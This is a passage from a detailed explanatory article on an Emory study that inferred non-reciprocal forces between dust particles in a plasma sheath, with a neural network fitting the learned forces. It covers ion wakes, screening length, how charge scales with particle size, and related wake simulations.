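Theory gives a good reason why the lower particle would "always" repel the upper one horizontally. The lower particle's wake lies beneath it, and so is further from the upper particle. If the wake also has less charge than the lower particle, its horizontal pull on the upper particle cannot outweigh the lower particle's push, whatever the height difference in the point-charge model. For the dust itself, the curves support "always" only over the distances and heights that the experiment covered.

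Which particle is leading can also change quickly. Two particles of the same size float at nearly the same average height, so as they bob, each can be the upper one for about a fiftieth of a second at a time. In that time, an acceleration of 44 millimetres per second squared, the value in the worked example, would move a particle less than 0.01 millimetres. A small particle and a large one stay in the same order for much longer. In this experiment, the average heights of the smallest and largest particles differed by almost 0.4 millimetres, so the smallest was usually leading.

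### A confirmed prediction

Nemenman says in the same article that the effect "was expected by some", which agrees with the paper's description of it as a confirmation. Qiao and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their vertical pair. In his thesis, Yu acknowledges that others had observed non-reciprocal forces, but writes that nobody had yet inferred them accurately from an experiment.

That is a little harsh on the earlier work, which produced specific values for particular pairs. But the Emory fits start at a horizontal distance of 0.3 millimetres, while Qiao and colleagues' particles were almost exactly aligned, so the two experiments mostly cover different arrangements.

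### Testing equal forces at equal heights

When particles 1 and 2 are both at 0.15 millimetres, their curves coincide. This result was almost inevitable because the network's size labels for the two particles are so similar.

Yu and colleagues compared two particles of different sizes, particle 1 and particle 3. Particle 3 had an average height of −0.053 millimetres and was therefore heavier. With both at 0.15 millimetres, the reduced force on particle 1 was 2.6 times that on particle 3. Multiplying the weaker curve by 2.6 made the two curves coincide at all the distances shown.

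If particle 3 is 2.6 times as heavy as particle 1, the forces are equal:

m₁f₁₃ = m₃f₃₁

The network's structure allows the ratio to vary with distance. If the network had learned a ratio of 2 at one distance and 3 at another, no single factor would have made the curves overlap.

Even a constant ratio does not prove that the forces are equal. Suppose particle 3 were only twice as heavy as particle 1, and the force on particle 1 were always 1.3 times as strong as the force on particle 3. The reduced forces would still differ by a factor of 2.6 at every distance. Similarly, Ivlev and colleagues could remove a constant imbalance from their equations by changing the masses.

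The mass check described earlier helps to rule out a large constant imbalance between small and large particles, which would have made the masses inferred from the pair forces disagree with those inferred from drag. A small imbalance could still be hidden in the scatter.

The two comparisons also help separate the effects of height and size. Particles 1 and 2 are nearly the same size, but the horizontal forces between them become unequal when their heights differ, as the wake explanation predicts. Particles 1 and 3 have different sizes, but the horizontal forces between them are equal when they are level, so a difference in size alone does not make the forces unequal.

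### A stronger force deeper in the sheath

The pair force depends on the particles' position in the sheath as well as the distance between them. Yu and colleagues showed this by keeping particles 1 and 2 level and 0.5 millimetres apart in the model while changing their height together. The force hardly changed near the top of the range, but further down it more than doubled over a descent of 0.2 millimetres.

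The researchers attribute most of this rise to the particles' charge, which increases deeper in the sheath. Because the force is proportional to the product of the two charges, it doubles when each charge rises by only about 41%. The screening length also changes near the edge of the sheath, but this has less effect at such a short distance. Doubling it from 0.42 to 0.84 millimetres would strengthen the force at 0.5 millimetres by about a third.

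Yu worked out how the charge varies with height by repeating the screened Coulomb fit at different heights. Each fit included only particles that regularly reached that height, meaning that it fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the particle's recorded heights. The fits therefore used different sets of particles, which Yu estimates could shift the charges by up to 5%.

The charge on each particle fell with height up to about 0.26 millimetres, then levelled off. Yu takes this height as the boundary between the sheath and the more uniform plasma above it. Particles 1 and 2 averaged just below the boundary, so they bobbed across it. In the first comparison, at heights of 0.15 and 0.30 millimetres, the lower particle is inside the sheath and the upper one is just outside.

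The network needs the height of each particle, not just the difference in height, because two particles 0.15 millimetres apart vertically can repel each other much more strongly deep in the sheath than near its top.

This sensitivity to height could make dust useful for studying the sheath. A metal probe is large enough to disturb the plasma around it, as Yu points out, while a dust particle has very little effect. Yu and colleagues suggest using the particles as local probes, with the learned forces showing how conditions change with height.

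### Where the screened Coulomb formula misses

Yu and colleagues fitted the screened Coulomb formula to the curves for particles at the same height. At a height of 0.15 millimetres, the fit gave a screening length of 0.42 millimetres for particles 1 and 2, and 0.48 millimetres for particles 1 and 3. With a screening length of 0.42 millimetres, the repulsion is about 60 times weaker at 1.2 millimetres than at 0.3, compared with 16 times weaker without screening.

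The formula follows the learned curves fairly well, but Yu and colleagues report a clear systematic error. They conclude that it is a good approximation for level particles, but not a law that holds at every distance.

They expected a misfit because the formula describes a single screened charge, while the real force also includes the pull of a wake. When two particles at the same height are very close together, each is much nearer to the other particle than to that particle's wake, so the direct repulsion dominates. When they are further apart, the distances to the other particle and its wake are almost the same, and the wake cancels part of the particle's charge. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, A and λ, to describe both situations, so the fitted charge and screening length partly reflect the wake.

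The fitting method also affects where the formula departs from the curve. A least-squares fit minimises the squared differences between the two, so large forces influence it much more than small ones. The force at 0.3 millimetres is about 60 times stronger than at 1.2 millimetres, so a 1% error at the shorter distance counts as much as an error of about 60% at the longer one. The formula can therefore be quite wrong about the weak forces between distant particles and still fit well overall.

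Some of the misfit could come from the network instead. Yu and colleagues tested their method on simulated dust, for which they knew the exact forces, and the network's predictions for particles at the same height were within 10% of the true values. That is accurate enough to show a twofold imbalance, but a difference of a few per cent between a learned curve and the formula may just be error in the network.

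### How much data supports each curve

The 15-particle experiment is the best of the five for studying the effect of height, because its particles bobbed the most. Their heights had an average standard deviation of 0.12 millimetres. If particles 1 and 2 bobbed independently by that amount, the standard deviation of the difference between their heights would be about 0.17 millimetres, so a difference of 0.15 millimetres would be common and one of 0.30 millimetres less common.

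The table shows how far each particle in the comparisons is from its own average height:

| Comparison | First particle's height (mm) | Distance from its average (mm) | Second particle's height (mm) | Distance from its average (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, unequal repulsion | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.30 | +0.07 |
| 1 and 2, lower one attracted | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.35 | +0.12 |
| 1 and 2, level | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
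| 1 and 3, level | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.15 | +0.20 |

The curves for the attraction and for the level pair of unequal particles probably rest on less data than the curves for unequal repulsion. The unequal repulsion involves heights that both particles would have passed through often, whereas the attraction requires one particle to be unusually low while the other is fairly high. In the level pair, particle 3 is 0.20 millimetres above its average height, which it would have reached only near the top of a large vertical oscillation.

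Height measurements also add some error, because their resolution is 0.1 millimetres, not much smaller than the 0.15-millimetre height difference in the first comparison. Random errors in height tend to blur any dependence on height, so they are more likely to hide an imbalance than to create one.

A more serious difficulty is that each acceleration is averaged over about two full bobs. If two similar particles bob steadily around the same height, each is the upper one for about half of that time. The non-reciprocal part of the force then keeps changing direction, so most of it cancels in the average.

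The tracks of particles 1 and 2 may therefore contain little direct evidence of the unequal forces the network gives for them. Stronger evidence probably comes from pairs of particles that differ in size, in which the smaller particle is usually on top and the imbalance does not cancel. The network can then apply what it learns from these pairs to particles of the same size.

For this to work, the network has to separate the effect of height from the effect of size, even though larger particles nearly always float lower. Yu's thesis compares the electric field with its slope, and this check supports the way the learned force changes when both particles move up or down together. It does not test the forces between particles at different heights. The 10% figure from the simulation does not test them either, because it applies to particles at the same height.

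### Distance, direction and other particles

The curves give only the horizontal part of the force, so they cannot show whether two particles at different heights push each other apart vertically.

The fits cover horizontal distances from 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres, although many of the particles were further apart. The force becomes hard to measure at long range. With a screening length of 0.42 millimetres, two 9.46-micrometre particles with 10,000 electron charges each would accelerate at only about 5 millimetres per second squared when 1.2 millimetres apart, which is about the same as the estimated error in a single averaged acceleration. Averaging over many moments can still reveal such a weak force, but a small error in the estimate of the much larger environmental force could easily distort the result.

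The model also has no term for a third particle's effect on the force between two others. Such an effect could arise if the third particle deflects ions before they reach the pair. During training, any such effect would end up in the pair forces, the environmental force or the remaining error.

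## How particle size changes the force's range and the charge

Yu and colleagues report two effects of particle size that standard theory does not predict. The repulsion between two large dust particles fades over a longer distance than the repulsion between two small ones. In some of the experiments, a particle's charge increases faster with its size than the theory predicts. Both results come from fitting the screened Coulomb formula to the forces between pairs of particles at equal heights, and that formula has no term for the ion wake.

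### Why the range should depend only on the plasma

The screening length λ describes how electrons and ions rearrange themselves around a charge. In his thesis, Yu derives it from two assumptions. The electrons and ions are each in thermal equilibrium, and the electric energy of an electron or ion near the particle is much smaller than its thermal energy. The extra positive charge at any point is then proportional to the electric potential there, which leads to

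1/λ² = (ne²/ε₀)(1/k_BT_e + 1/k_BT_i)

Here n is the number of electrons per unit volume, which equals the number of ions per unit volume, e is the size of an electron's charge, and T_e and T_i are the electron and ion temperatures. The formula includes no property of the dust particle. Doubling the particle's charge doubles the potential everywhere, but the potential still falls off over the same distance.

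For the densities and temperatures at Emory, the formula gives a screening length λ of 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres, with the cold ions doing most of the screening. If the ions flow too fast to contribute to screening, only the electron term remains, and λ is the 1 to 2 millimetres mentioned earlier. In both cases, λ should be the same for all particles at a given height.

Yu warns that the second assumption usually fails. In his example, a particle has 15,000 electron charges and the screening length is 1 millimetre. An ion half a millimetre away then has electric energy about equal to its thermal energy at room temperature, and a closer ion has more. The plasma's response is no longer proportional to the potential, so how quickly the force fades with distance could depend on the particle's charge, and therefore on its size.

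### An almost threefold difference

Yu and colleagues could not get good fits with a single screening length for all particles, so they gave each particle its own value and used the geometric mean, √(λ_iλ_j), for each pair. Yu says using the mean has no basis in physical theory. It only reduces the number of values to fit, from 105 (one for each pair) to 15 in the 15-particle experiment.

In that experiment, the researchers compared small particles 1 and 2 with large particles 4 and 5, all at a height of 0.03 millimetres. The fitted screening length was almost three times longer for the large pair. If the screening lengths were 0.4 and 1.2 millimetres, for example, increasing the distance from 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres would make the force 66 times weaker with the shorter length but only 21 times weaker with the longer one.

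The particles have to be at the same height for this comparison because the screening length also changes with height. Near the top of the sheath, the screening length for particles 1 and 2 rises above 1.2 millimetres, the longest distance in the fit, so the model cannot give an accurate value there. Larger particles rest lower, so methods that analyse small vibrations cannot easily compare sizes this way, but the Emory particles bob enough to reach the same height.

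None of the four particles spends much time at a height of 0.03 millimetres, which is about 0.20 millimetres below the average height of the small particles and 0.18 to 0.19 millimetres above that of the large ones. The typical vertical spread in this experiment was 0.12 millimetres, so the small particles reached that height near the bottom of their motion and the large ones near the top. The network therefore has less data there than at either pair's usual height.

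### How a wake shortens the fitted range

Yu and colleagues attribute the size dependence to the ion wakes. At longer distances, a wake cancels more of its particle's charge, so the force between particles at the same height falls faster than it would with electron screening alone. A formula without a wake can match this only with a shorter screening length. If the wake's strength or extent depends on particle size, the fitted length will too. The fitted length is therefore an effective value that can vary from pair to pair even when the plasma's own screening length does not.

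The point-charge model from earlier gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose the true screening length is 1 millimetre and each wake is 0.3 millimetres below its particle. The table shows the screening length that a formula without a wake would need to match the ratio of the forces at 0.3 and 1.2 millimetres:

| Wake charge fraction | Force at 0.3 mm divided by force at 1.2 mm | Screening length needed (mm) |
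|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 59 | 0.42 |

A stronger wake gives a shorter fitted length, so if only the wake's strength varies, the large particles must have weaker wakes relative to their charge. In this example, the wake charge fraction would have to drop from about 0.9 to nearly zero to change the fitted length almost threefold. With a true screening length of 2 millimetres, a smaller drop, from 0.8 to 0.2, would change it by a factor of 2.7.

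The fitted screening length also depends on the wake's position. With a wake charge fraction of 0.5 and a true screening length of 1 millimetre, moving the wake from 0.3 to 0.1 millimetres below the particle increases the fitted length from 0.61 to 0.83 millimetres. The wake explanation is plausible, but it requires large and small particles to have quite different wakes, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the wakes separately.

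In his 2024 thesis, Yu took the result as a sign that particle size might affect the screening by ions and electrons "in new, unexpected ways", possibly with some influence from the magnetic field. The later paper instead offers wakes as the explanation and warns that the fitted values need careful interpretation.

Yu and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Carstensen, Greiner and Piel that had already used small vibrations of the dust to find a longer screening length for larger particles. In *Comparison of non-invasive diagnostics for particle charge and screening length*, the same physicists also compared two ways of measuring the charge and screening length in flat groups of dust.

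### Why the charge should be proportional to the radius

The standard theory of dust charging is orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory. It ignores collisions and assumes that the temperatures and densities of the electrons and ions are known and uniform. A particle's charge settles when it collects electrons and ions at equal rates. For a sphere of diameter d, these rates are proportional to

electrons: d²n_ev_e e^(−x)

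ions: d²n_iv_i(1 + xT_e/T_i)

The densities are n_e and n_i, and the typical random speeds are v_e and v_i. In the exponential, e is again the base of natural logarithms, and x is the energy an electron needs to reach the surface, divided by k_BT_e. The exponential accounts for the slower electrons that the negative particle turns back. The term in brackets is larger than 1 because the particle pulls in some ions that would otherwise miss it.

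When the two rates are equal, d² cancels:

n_ev_e e^(−x) = n_iv_i(1 + xT_e/T_i)

The value of x depends only on the plasma, so spheres of every size in the same place have the same surface potential. In argon with equal electron and ion densities, an electron temperature of 1.5 electronvolts and an ion temperature of 0.04 electronvolts, x is about 2.8, which puts the surface about 4.1 volts below the surrounding plasma.

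To get from potential to charge, OML theory treats the particle as a spherical capacitor:

q = 2πε₀dV

Here q is the size of the charge and V is the size of the surface potential. A 10-micrometre sphere at 4.1 volts would carry about 14,000 electron charges, fairly close to the 10,000 or so that Yu and colleagues report. Since V is the same for every sphere, the charge is proportional to the diameter, and so to the radius. Mass is proportional to the cube of the diameter, which gives the expected rule

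q ∝ m^(1/3)

Physicists already knew that OML theory gives poor values in a sheath. *Dust particle charge and screening in the collisional RF plasma sheath* attributes this to the shortage of electrons there and the fast downward drift of the ions. But neither should change the exponent by itself, because fewer electrons or faster ions would change the surface potential of all particles at a given height while leaving both collection rates proportional to d². The exponent can differ from 1/3 only if something makes the surface potential depend on size.

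### Exponents from 0.30 to 0.80

Yu and colleagues fitted the rule q ∝ m^p to the charges and masses in each of the five experiments. The exponent p ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure. In an earlier conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems* (2023), Yu, Burton and colleagues described a single exponent of 0.74 as "a new scaling law".

A particle with eight times the mass of another has twice the diameter. The table shows how much larger its charge and surface potential would be for each exponent, with both particles at the same height:

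| Exponent p | Charge multiplied by | Surface potential multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 0.93 |
| 1/3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.74 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

The Emory particles cover a smaller range, with the heaviest about four times the mass of the lightest. A 12.8-micrometre sphere is 2.5 times heavier than a 9.46-micrometre one. It should have 1.4 times the charge under the standard rule, but an exponent of 0.80 gives 2.1 times.

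This is hard to reconcile with the balance of electrons and ions. If the smaller sphere has 10,000 electron charges, its surface potential is 3.0 volts, and an exponent of 0.80 puts the larger one at 4.7 volts. At an electron temperature of 1.5 electronvolts, the larger sphere would collect a third as many electrons per unit of surface area as the smaller one. Its charge could be steady only if it also collected a third as many ions per unit of area. OML theory predicts that it would collect more ions per unit of area than the smaller sphere, because a more negative particle attracts more ions.

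The lowest exponent, 0.30, came from the 15-particle experiment at the lowest pressure, 0.75 pascals. It is close enough to 1/3 that the standard rule may hold there. The screening length in that experiment differed almost threefold between small and large pairs, so the force can have an unexpected range even if the charge follows the standard rule.

### How strong the link with pressure is

The evidence that the exponent increases with pressure comes from only three different pressures, because three of the five experiments were at 1.00 pascal. Yu writes in his thesis that "more data is needed" to determine the relationship. The number of particles and the plasma conditions also differed between experiments, so something other than pressure could have changed the exponent.

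The 18-particle experiment, run at 1.20 pascals, gave the highest exponent. Its particles had the smallest vertical spread, 0.033 millimetres, which makes it harder to compare particles of different sizes at the same height. If the small and large particles floated far apart, the network would have extrapolated the forces for arrangements that never occurred.

The expected height difference between particles of different sizes depends on the exponent relating charge to mass. A particle floats where qE = mg, so if charge were proportional to mass (an exponent of 1), every size would float at the same height. In the 15-particle experiment, two particles with a mass ratio of 2.6 floated about 0.29 millimetres apart. If the sheath had the same structure at 1.20 pascals, the 9.46- and 12.8-micrometre spheres would float about 0.26 millimetres apart with an exponent of 1/3, but only about 0.08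 millimetres with an exponent of 0.80.

Particles of the two sizes could sometimes be at the same height if the gap were 0.08 millimetres, which would make the comparison reasonable, but they almost never would be if it were 0.26 millimetres. The average heights in the 18-particle experiment could therefore provide a rough check on the exponent without the fitted charges, though the sheath's structure may well change with pressure.

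### Why collisions push the exponent the other way

The exponent changed with pressure, so one obvious possible cause is collisions between ions and gas atoms, which OML theory ignores. In a common kind of collision called charge exchange, a fast ion takes an electron from a slow atom, producing a fast neutral atom and a slow ion. If this happens near a dust particle, the slow ion may not have enough energy to escape and can fall onto the particle, making the particle less negative.

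Yu and colleagues explain that this should affect larger particles more, because they can capture slow ions from further away. As a rough guide, the number of ions a particle captures this way depends on the volume around it from which they cannot escape, while the number that hit it directly depends on its surface area. Collisions should therefore reduce the charge on large particles by a larger fraction and lower the exponent below 1/3. Higher pressure means more collisions, so the exponent should fall as the pressure rises, but the measured exponent rose.

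Collisions could still lower the charge on the particles at Emory, even though the gas is thin. Ratynskaia (2004) points out that this can happen even when ions travel much further between collisions than the screening length. At higher pressures, the effect can be large. Kersten (2008), in *Micro-Particles as Electrostatic Probes for Plasma Sheath Diagnostics*, considered a 12.5-micrometre particle in argon at 8 pascals. OML theory gave a maximum of 32,600 electron charges, while a model with collisions gave 19,700, about 40% less. Kersten's own estimate was 25,500.

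*Simple method to measure the interaction potential of dielectric grains* reports that the charge and the screening length decreased as the pressure rose in a radio-frequency sheath. This fits the theory of collisions, but it describes how the overall charge changes and does not give an exponent for size. Fortov (2001) found a "strongly nonlinear" relationship between charge and size, so the Emory group was not the first to find that charge is not simply proportional to size.

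Yu and colleagues conclude that the cause of the high exponents remains unclear. Yu finds the exponents particularly surprising because the experiments used small particles at low pressure, where he expected OML theory to be most accurate.

### Whether the fitted charges are right

The authors give two reasons to trust the charges. The masses agree with those from drag, which suggests that the fit also gets the strength of the force right. And the wake should have a negligible effect on the force between particles very close together.

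Neither reason is conclusive. A pair's mass ratio comes from the ratio of its two reduced forces, in which the charges cancel, so the masses could be right even if the charges were wrong. The fit also starts at 0.3 millimetres, where the wake reduced the repulsion by about 30% in the earlier worked example.

A simulation provides a better test. Yu and colleagues simulated 15 particles, averaging 10 micrometres in diameter, in a bowl-shaped confining field with a swirling force like the one in the experiments. They gave each particle a charge proportional to its diameter, a wake charge fraction of 0.5 and a screening length of 0.80 millimetres. They then added random errors to the positions, trained the model on the simulated tracks and fitted the screened Coulomb formula to the result.

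The fitted screening lengths were 0.48 millimetres for a small pair and 0.52 millimetres for a large pair, 35% to 40% below the true value. The wake did shorten the fitted length, which supports part of the wake explanation. But the two lengths differed by only 8%, although the large particles were about three times heavier. The method therefore does not by itself make a constant screening length appear to vary almost threefold with size.

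The fitted charges were 5% to 10% too low, and the exponent came out at 0.31 instead of 1/3. Random errors in the tracks, the averaging of accelerations or the fitting method are therefore unlikely to have produced an exponent of 0.80 from charges that followed the standard rule.

The simulation gave every particle the same wake charge fraction and put every wake at the same distance below its particle, so it cannot rule out errors from wakes that vary with particle size. The authors' explanation for the range requires real wakes to vary with size in some way. If larger particles have proportionally weaker wakes, as the calculation above suggests, the fit would underestimate the charges on small particles more than those on large ones, making the exponent too high.

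The error would probably be modest if the wakes were no stronger than in the simulation. If the fit underestimated the charge on a 9.46-micrometre particle by 10% and got the charge on a 12.8-micrometre particle exactly right, the fitted exponent would be about 0.45 instead of 1/3. To produce an exponent of 0.80, the fit would have to underestimate the smaller particle's charge by about 35% relative to the larger one's.

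Stronger wakes might cause an error that large. The simulation also leaves out some plasma effects, such as the charge a particle can lose inside another particle's wake. A next test could be to simulate wakes that vary enough with particle size to reproduce the threefold difference in range, and see what exponent the fit gives.

### What Emory's press article says about size

Emory News describes both results as corrections to "wrong assumptions about dusty plasma". Nemenman says there that the increase in charge with particle size is "not necessarily proportional to the radius". This matches the paper, and "not necessarily" is accurate because one of the five exponents is close to the standard value.

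He adds that the relationship "depends on the density and temperature of the plasma". The authors instead compare the exponent with the gas pressure. Changing the pressure can alter the plasma's density and temperature, but the five experiments do not separate their effects. The article also omits the authors' conclusion that the cause is unclear.

The article says that how quickly the force drops with distance depends on particle size, which is a fair description of the learned force. But it contrasts this with a theory in which size has no effect, without mentioning that the theory describes the screening around a single charge. The Emory fit combines that screening with the pull of the wake, so a size-dependent result does not show that the theory is wrong about the screening.

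## Plasma effects that a fixed wake charge leaves out

The point-charge model represents each particle's wake as a fixed fraction of the particle's charge, placed a fixed distance below it. In a real plasma, the fraction and the distance can both change, and so can the charge on a particle that enters another's wake. Gas collisions, magnetic fields and the electrode also affect the force. Some of these effects can make the forces on two particles unequal, while others only change the size of an existing imbalance.

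### Losing charge in a wake

A particle inside another's wake collects more positive ions than usual and becomes less negative.

Matthews and colleagues, at Baylor University, simulated this for two particles in argon, one above the other. Their program follows the ions, in groups of roughly 100, for about a microsecond and counts those that hit each particle. It then holds the ions still and lets the dust move for a tenth of a millisecond. The lower particle bobbed in the upper one's wake for 0.15 seconds before a simulated laser pushed it out sideways. The researchers ran the simulation with ions flowing at 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 times the sound speed.

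The lower particle lost a significant part of its charge as it approached the upper one, whose charge stayed nearly constant. The region where the loss exceeded 5% narrowed as the ion speed increased. At the slowest speed, the loss was greatest when the particles were closest together, but at the sound speed it peaked when the lower particle was about 0.6 millimetres below the upper one.

Both forces in the point-charge model are proportional to the product of the two charges, so charge loss alone does not make the pair force more one-sided. If the lower particle in the worked example lost 20% of its charge, the repulsion on it would fall from 2.80 to 2.24 units and the repulsion on the upper particle from 5.29 to 4.23, leaving the ratio at 1.9.

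But the charge also determines how strongly the sheath and the confining field push on the particle. Losing 10% of its charge reduces the lift by a tenth of the particle's weight, which is about seven times the unscreened repulsion from a neighbour half a millimetre away. At Emory, the particle would sink about 0.04 millimetres before the stronger field further down balanced its weight again. There would be no matching change in the force on the upper particle.

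The horizontal effect could also be large. In the Emory simulation, a 10% charge loss would change the acceleration of a particle 1 millimetre from the centre by about 45 millimetres per second squared, similar to the pair's acceleration from the non-reciprocal part of the force in the worked example. This change is along the confining field, which need not be parallel to the line between the two particles.

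Charge loss probably affects only some of the Emory data, because the region where it happens is narrow at high ion speeds and the force fits start at a horizontal distance of 0.3 millimetres. It is also unlikely to explain the high charge exponents. Large particles float lower, so they should spend more time in other particles' wakes. This would reduce their charge and make the exponent smaller.

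Matthews and colleagues also found that the lower particle's charge depended on whether it was approaching the upper one or moving away. They suggest this is because the lower particle was moving toward or away from the densest part of the wake. However, the program smooths each particle's charge over about 2 milliseconds, while a real particle recharges in microseconds, so the smoothing may have caused some of the difference.

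### Wakes that merge

Each particle also changes the other's wake. Matthews and colleagues measured the extra positive charge below each particle when one was 1.2 millimetres above the other. The table gives it as a fraction of the particle's own charge:

| Ion speed divided by sound speed | Upper particle's wake | Lower particle's wake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.32 |

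At the sound speed, the lower particle's wake contained more than seven times as much charge as the upper particle's, although the point-charge model gives both wakes the same fraction. When the gap was less than about 0.5 millimetres, the densest region below the upper particle disappeared and a single dense region formed at or below the lower particle.

These fractions can't directly replace the wake charge fraction in the point-charge model. With the sound-speed values, the worked example would give a repulsion of 6.2 units on the lower particle and 5.6 on the upper one, reversing the imbalance. Yet the same simulations show the upper particle attracting the lower one, more strongly at higher ion speeds. The measurement includes only regions where the ions are at least 1.6 times as dense as normal, so it probably misses much of a long, thin wake.

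The researchers also mapped the sideways force and found that attraction exceeds repulsion in a wedge-shaped region below the upper particle. This region moves down and narrows as the ions speed up. The ions always pull the upper particle down harder than they pull the lower one, which reduces the vertical repulsion between the particles. This difference in pull shrinks as the ion speed rises.

Matthews and colleagues consider a fixed wake charge a fair approximation for particles at the same height, whose wakes are nearly identical. For one particle above another, a sphere of charge closely reproduced the electric potential below the upper particle when ions flowed at the sound speed. A stretched ellipsoid worked better at slower flow speeds.

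More recent simulations let the plasma change as well. *Structural States of Filamentary Microgravity Dusty Plasma* (2025) uses the Baylor program with conditions from a simulation of the PK-4 experiment, where waves of ionisation keep changing the dust's charge and its wakes. In *Ion wake-mediated dust interactions under PK-4 conditions*, Jimenez Marti, Rodriguez Saenz and colleagues (2026) point out that point-charge models often need parameters chosen for one arrangement of dust. They propose a more general formula for the potential and use it in a small simulation of moving dust. The formula describes PK-4 conditions, so it would need testing before anyone applied it to the Emory sheath.

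### Strongly charged particles

In the simplest theory of wakes, doubling a particle's charge doubles the potential of its wake. This linear response fails when the charge is large. In simulations by Hutchinson, increasing the charge tenfold made the wake's peak only about three times higher, so the wake was about a third as strong relative to the charge. This weakening reduces the imbalance between the forces that two particles exert on each other.

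The weakening should be small in the Emory experiment. Its particles have only about half the relative charge of those in Hutchinson's weaker case, where the response was nearly linear.

Non-linear wakes are one possible reason why the range of the force depends on particle size, because larger particles would have weaker wakes relative to their charge. In the 15-particle experiment, the largest particles had about 1.5 times the charge of the smallest. Even if wakes weakened with charge as quickly as they do between Hutchinson's two cases, the largest particles' wakes would be only about a fifth weaker relative to their charge. The earlier estimates required a drop from 0.8 to 0.2 or more, so this effect is much too small on its own.

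### Predicting the force from one particle's wake

The upper particle's wake can push the lower one sideways in two ways. Its electric field acts on the lower particle's charge, and it also deflects the ions that strike or pass the lower particle, which changes the drag they exert on it. An earlier study claimed that the change in drag was sometimes more important than the direct electric force.

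Hutchinson (2011), in *Forces on a Small Grain in the Nonlinear Plasma Wake of Another*, tested this with ions flowing at the sound speed. He placed a second particle with the same charge 2, 3.5 or 5 electron screening lengths below the first and varied its sideways offset. As in his 2012 study, he compared the total sideways force with the force expected from the electric field of the first particle's wake alone. At 3.5 screening lengths, the total force at its peak was about 20% larger than expected. Otherwise the two agreed within the simulation's uncertainty.

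The drag effect matters less for smaller particles. Hutchinson's relative charge of 0.1 is about ten times the Emory value, so the electric field alone should be an even better guide at Emory. But he fixed both charges in advance, so his test could not show the effect of charge loss. His smallest vertical distance would correspond to at least 2 millimetres at Emory, much larger than the height differences in the learned curves.

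The direction of the force changed with distance. At 2 screening lengths, the wake pulled the lower particle toward the line directly below the upper one. At 3.5 and 5, it pushed the particle away from that line because the ions had spread out again. A single positive charge cannot produce this push. Hutchinson suggests that the push could explain why some pairs settle at an angle, as Hebner's most widely spaced pairs did.

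### Slow ions and gas collisions

When the ions flow slowly, the wake and its sideways pull almost disappear. Hutchinson found one exception, for a large particle in a gas where ions collided often. When the ions flowed at a tenth of the sound speed, the particle still attracted its neighbour with roughly a tenth of the force at the sound speed. He attributes this mainly to ions converging on the upper particle and dragging the lower one toward it. The pull was negligible when the charge was ten times smaller.

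Collisions can also weaken the wake at higher speeds. Hutchinson simulated ions that travelled about one electron screening length between collisions. The collisions removed the ripples further downstream and lowered the first peak by up to 40%. For the smaller charge, the sideways force fell by about 30%. *Collision induced amplification of wakes in streaming plasmas* (2017) reports that collisions strengthened the wake instead.

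Collisions also affect how fast the ions are moving when they reach the dust. Hutchinson (2013), in *Particle in cell calculation of plasma force on a small grain*, simulated sheaths with different collision rates. When ions travelled about one screening length between collisions, a weightless particle could float where the ions moved at less than a tenth of the sound speed. When they travelled 100 screening lengths between collisions, the ions moved at about the sound speed or faster wherever a particle could float.

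The Emory sheath is between these cases. At 1 pascal, an argon ion travels very roughly 4 millimetres between collisions, which is a few electron screening lengths. Real dust also has weight, so it floats deeper in the sheath, where the ions are faster. Collisions could still make the wakes at Emory somewhat weaker than a theory that ignores collisions predicts, which would change the strength of the imbalance.

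### Ion shadows

A particle absorbs some of the ions that would otherwise have hit its neighbour. The neighbour receives fewer hits on the side facing the particle, so the ions hitting its other side push it toward the particle. This is called ion shadowing.

The shadowing force on particle i is proportional to a_j p_i, where a_j measures how many ions particle j absorbs and p_i measures how much momentum i takes from the ions. The force on j is proportional to a_i p_j. These products are equal for identical particles, so shadowing adds a reciprocal attraction in a plasma at rest. If the particles differ in size, the products can differ, making the forces non-reciprocal even without a wake. This can happen because a particle also takes momentum from ions it deflects without absorbing, and absorption and deflection need not grow with size at the same rate.

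The ion shadow should hardly affect the horizontal forces at Emory. A 10-micrometre particle with 10,000 electron charges would absorb only ions that would otherwise pass within about 0.011 millimetres of its centre. Since these ions come from above, the shadow is a narrow column below the particle, and the learned curves begin 0.3 millimetres to the side.

Absorption also has little effect on the rest of the wake. Hutchinson (2011), in *Non-linear collisionless plasma wakes of small particles*, found that absorption does not matter far downstream unless the particle's radius exceeds a tenth of a screening length. The Emory particles' radii are less than a tenth of that threshold.

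### Magnetic fields

A strong enough magnetic field can weaken the attraction to a wake by bending the paths of moving ions. Shu and colleagues judge that their field of about 0.04 tesla is far too weak to do this. The force study used a magnet of the same size.

An argon ion moving at 2 kilometres per second across a 0.04 tesla magnetic field would follow a circle with a radius of about 21 millimetres, so its path would shift sideways by only about 0.02 millimetres over a fall of 1 millimetre.

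A much stronger horizontal magnetic field could make every wake lean the same way. Two identical particles at the same height would then be at different distances from each other's wakes, so even the horizontal forces between them could be unequal. *Transverse magnetic field influence on wakefield in complex plasmas* (2019) simulates the wake of a stationary particle in such a field.

### Charge in the electrode

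The dust and its wakes also move charge around in the metal electrode below, and this charge pushes or pulls on the dust. Ignatov calculated the effect for two particles at the same height, assuming a uniform plasma and the same single-speed ion stream as in his wake calculation.

If the ions move faster than sound, the particles always repel each other. If they are slower, the electrode can make the particles attract. At large distances, this happens when

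sin(a√(1/M² − 1)) < 0

Here a is the height above the electrode in electron screening lengths, and M is the Mach number. The ions at Emory are probably too fast for this attraction to appear. At a height of 4.2 millimetres, with a screening length of 1 to 2 millimetres, they would have to slow to between 0.56 and 0.80 times the sound speed.

The electrode affects two identical particles at the same height equally, so it adds to the horizontal force between them without making it non-reciprocal. In slow ion flow, this added force falls off more gradually with distance than a screened Coulomb force. Ignatov warns against drawing quantitative conclusions from such a simple model.

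### What the Emory network can and cannot absorb

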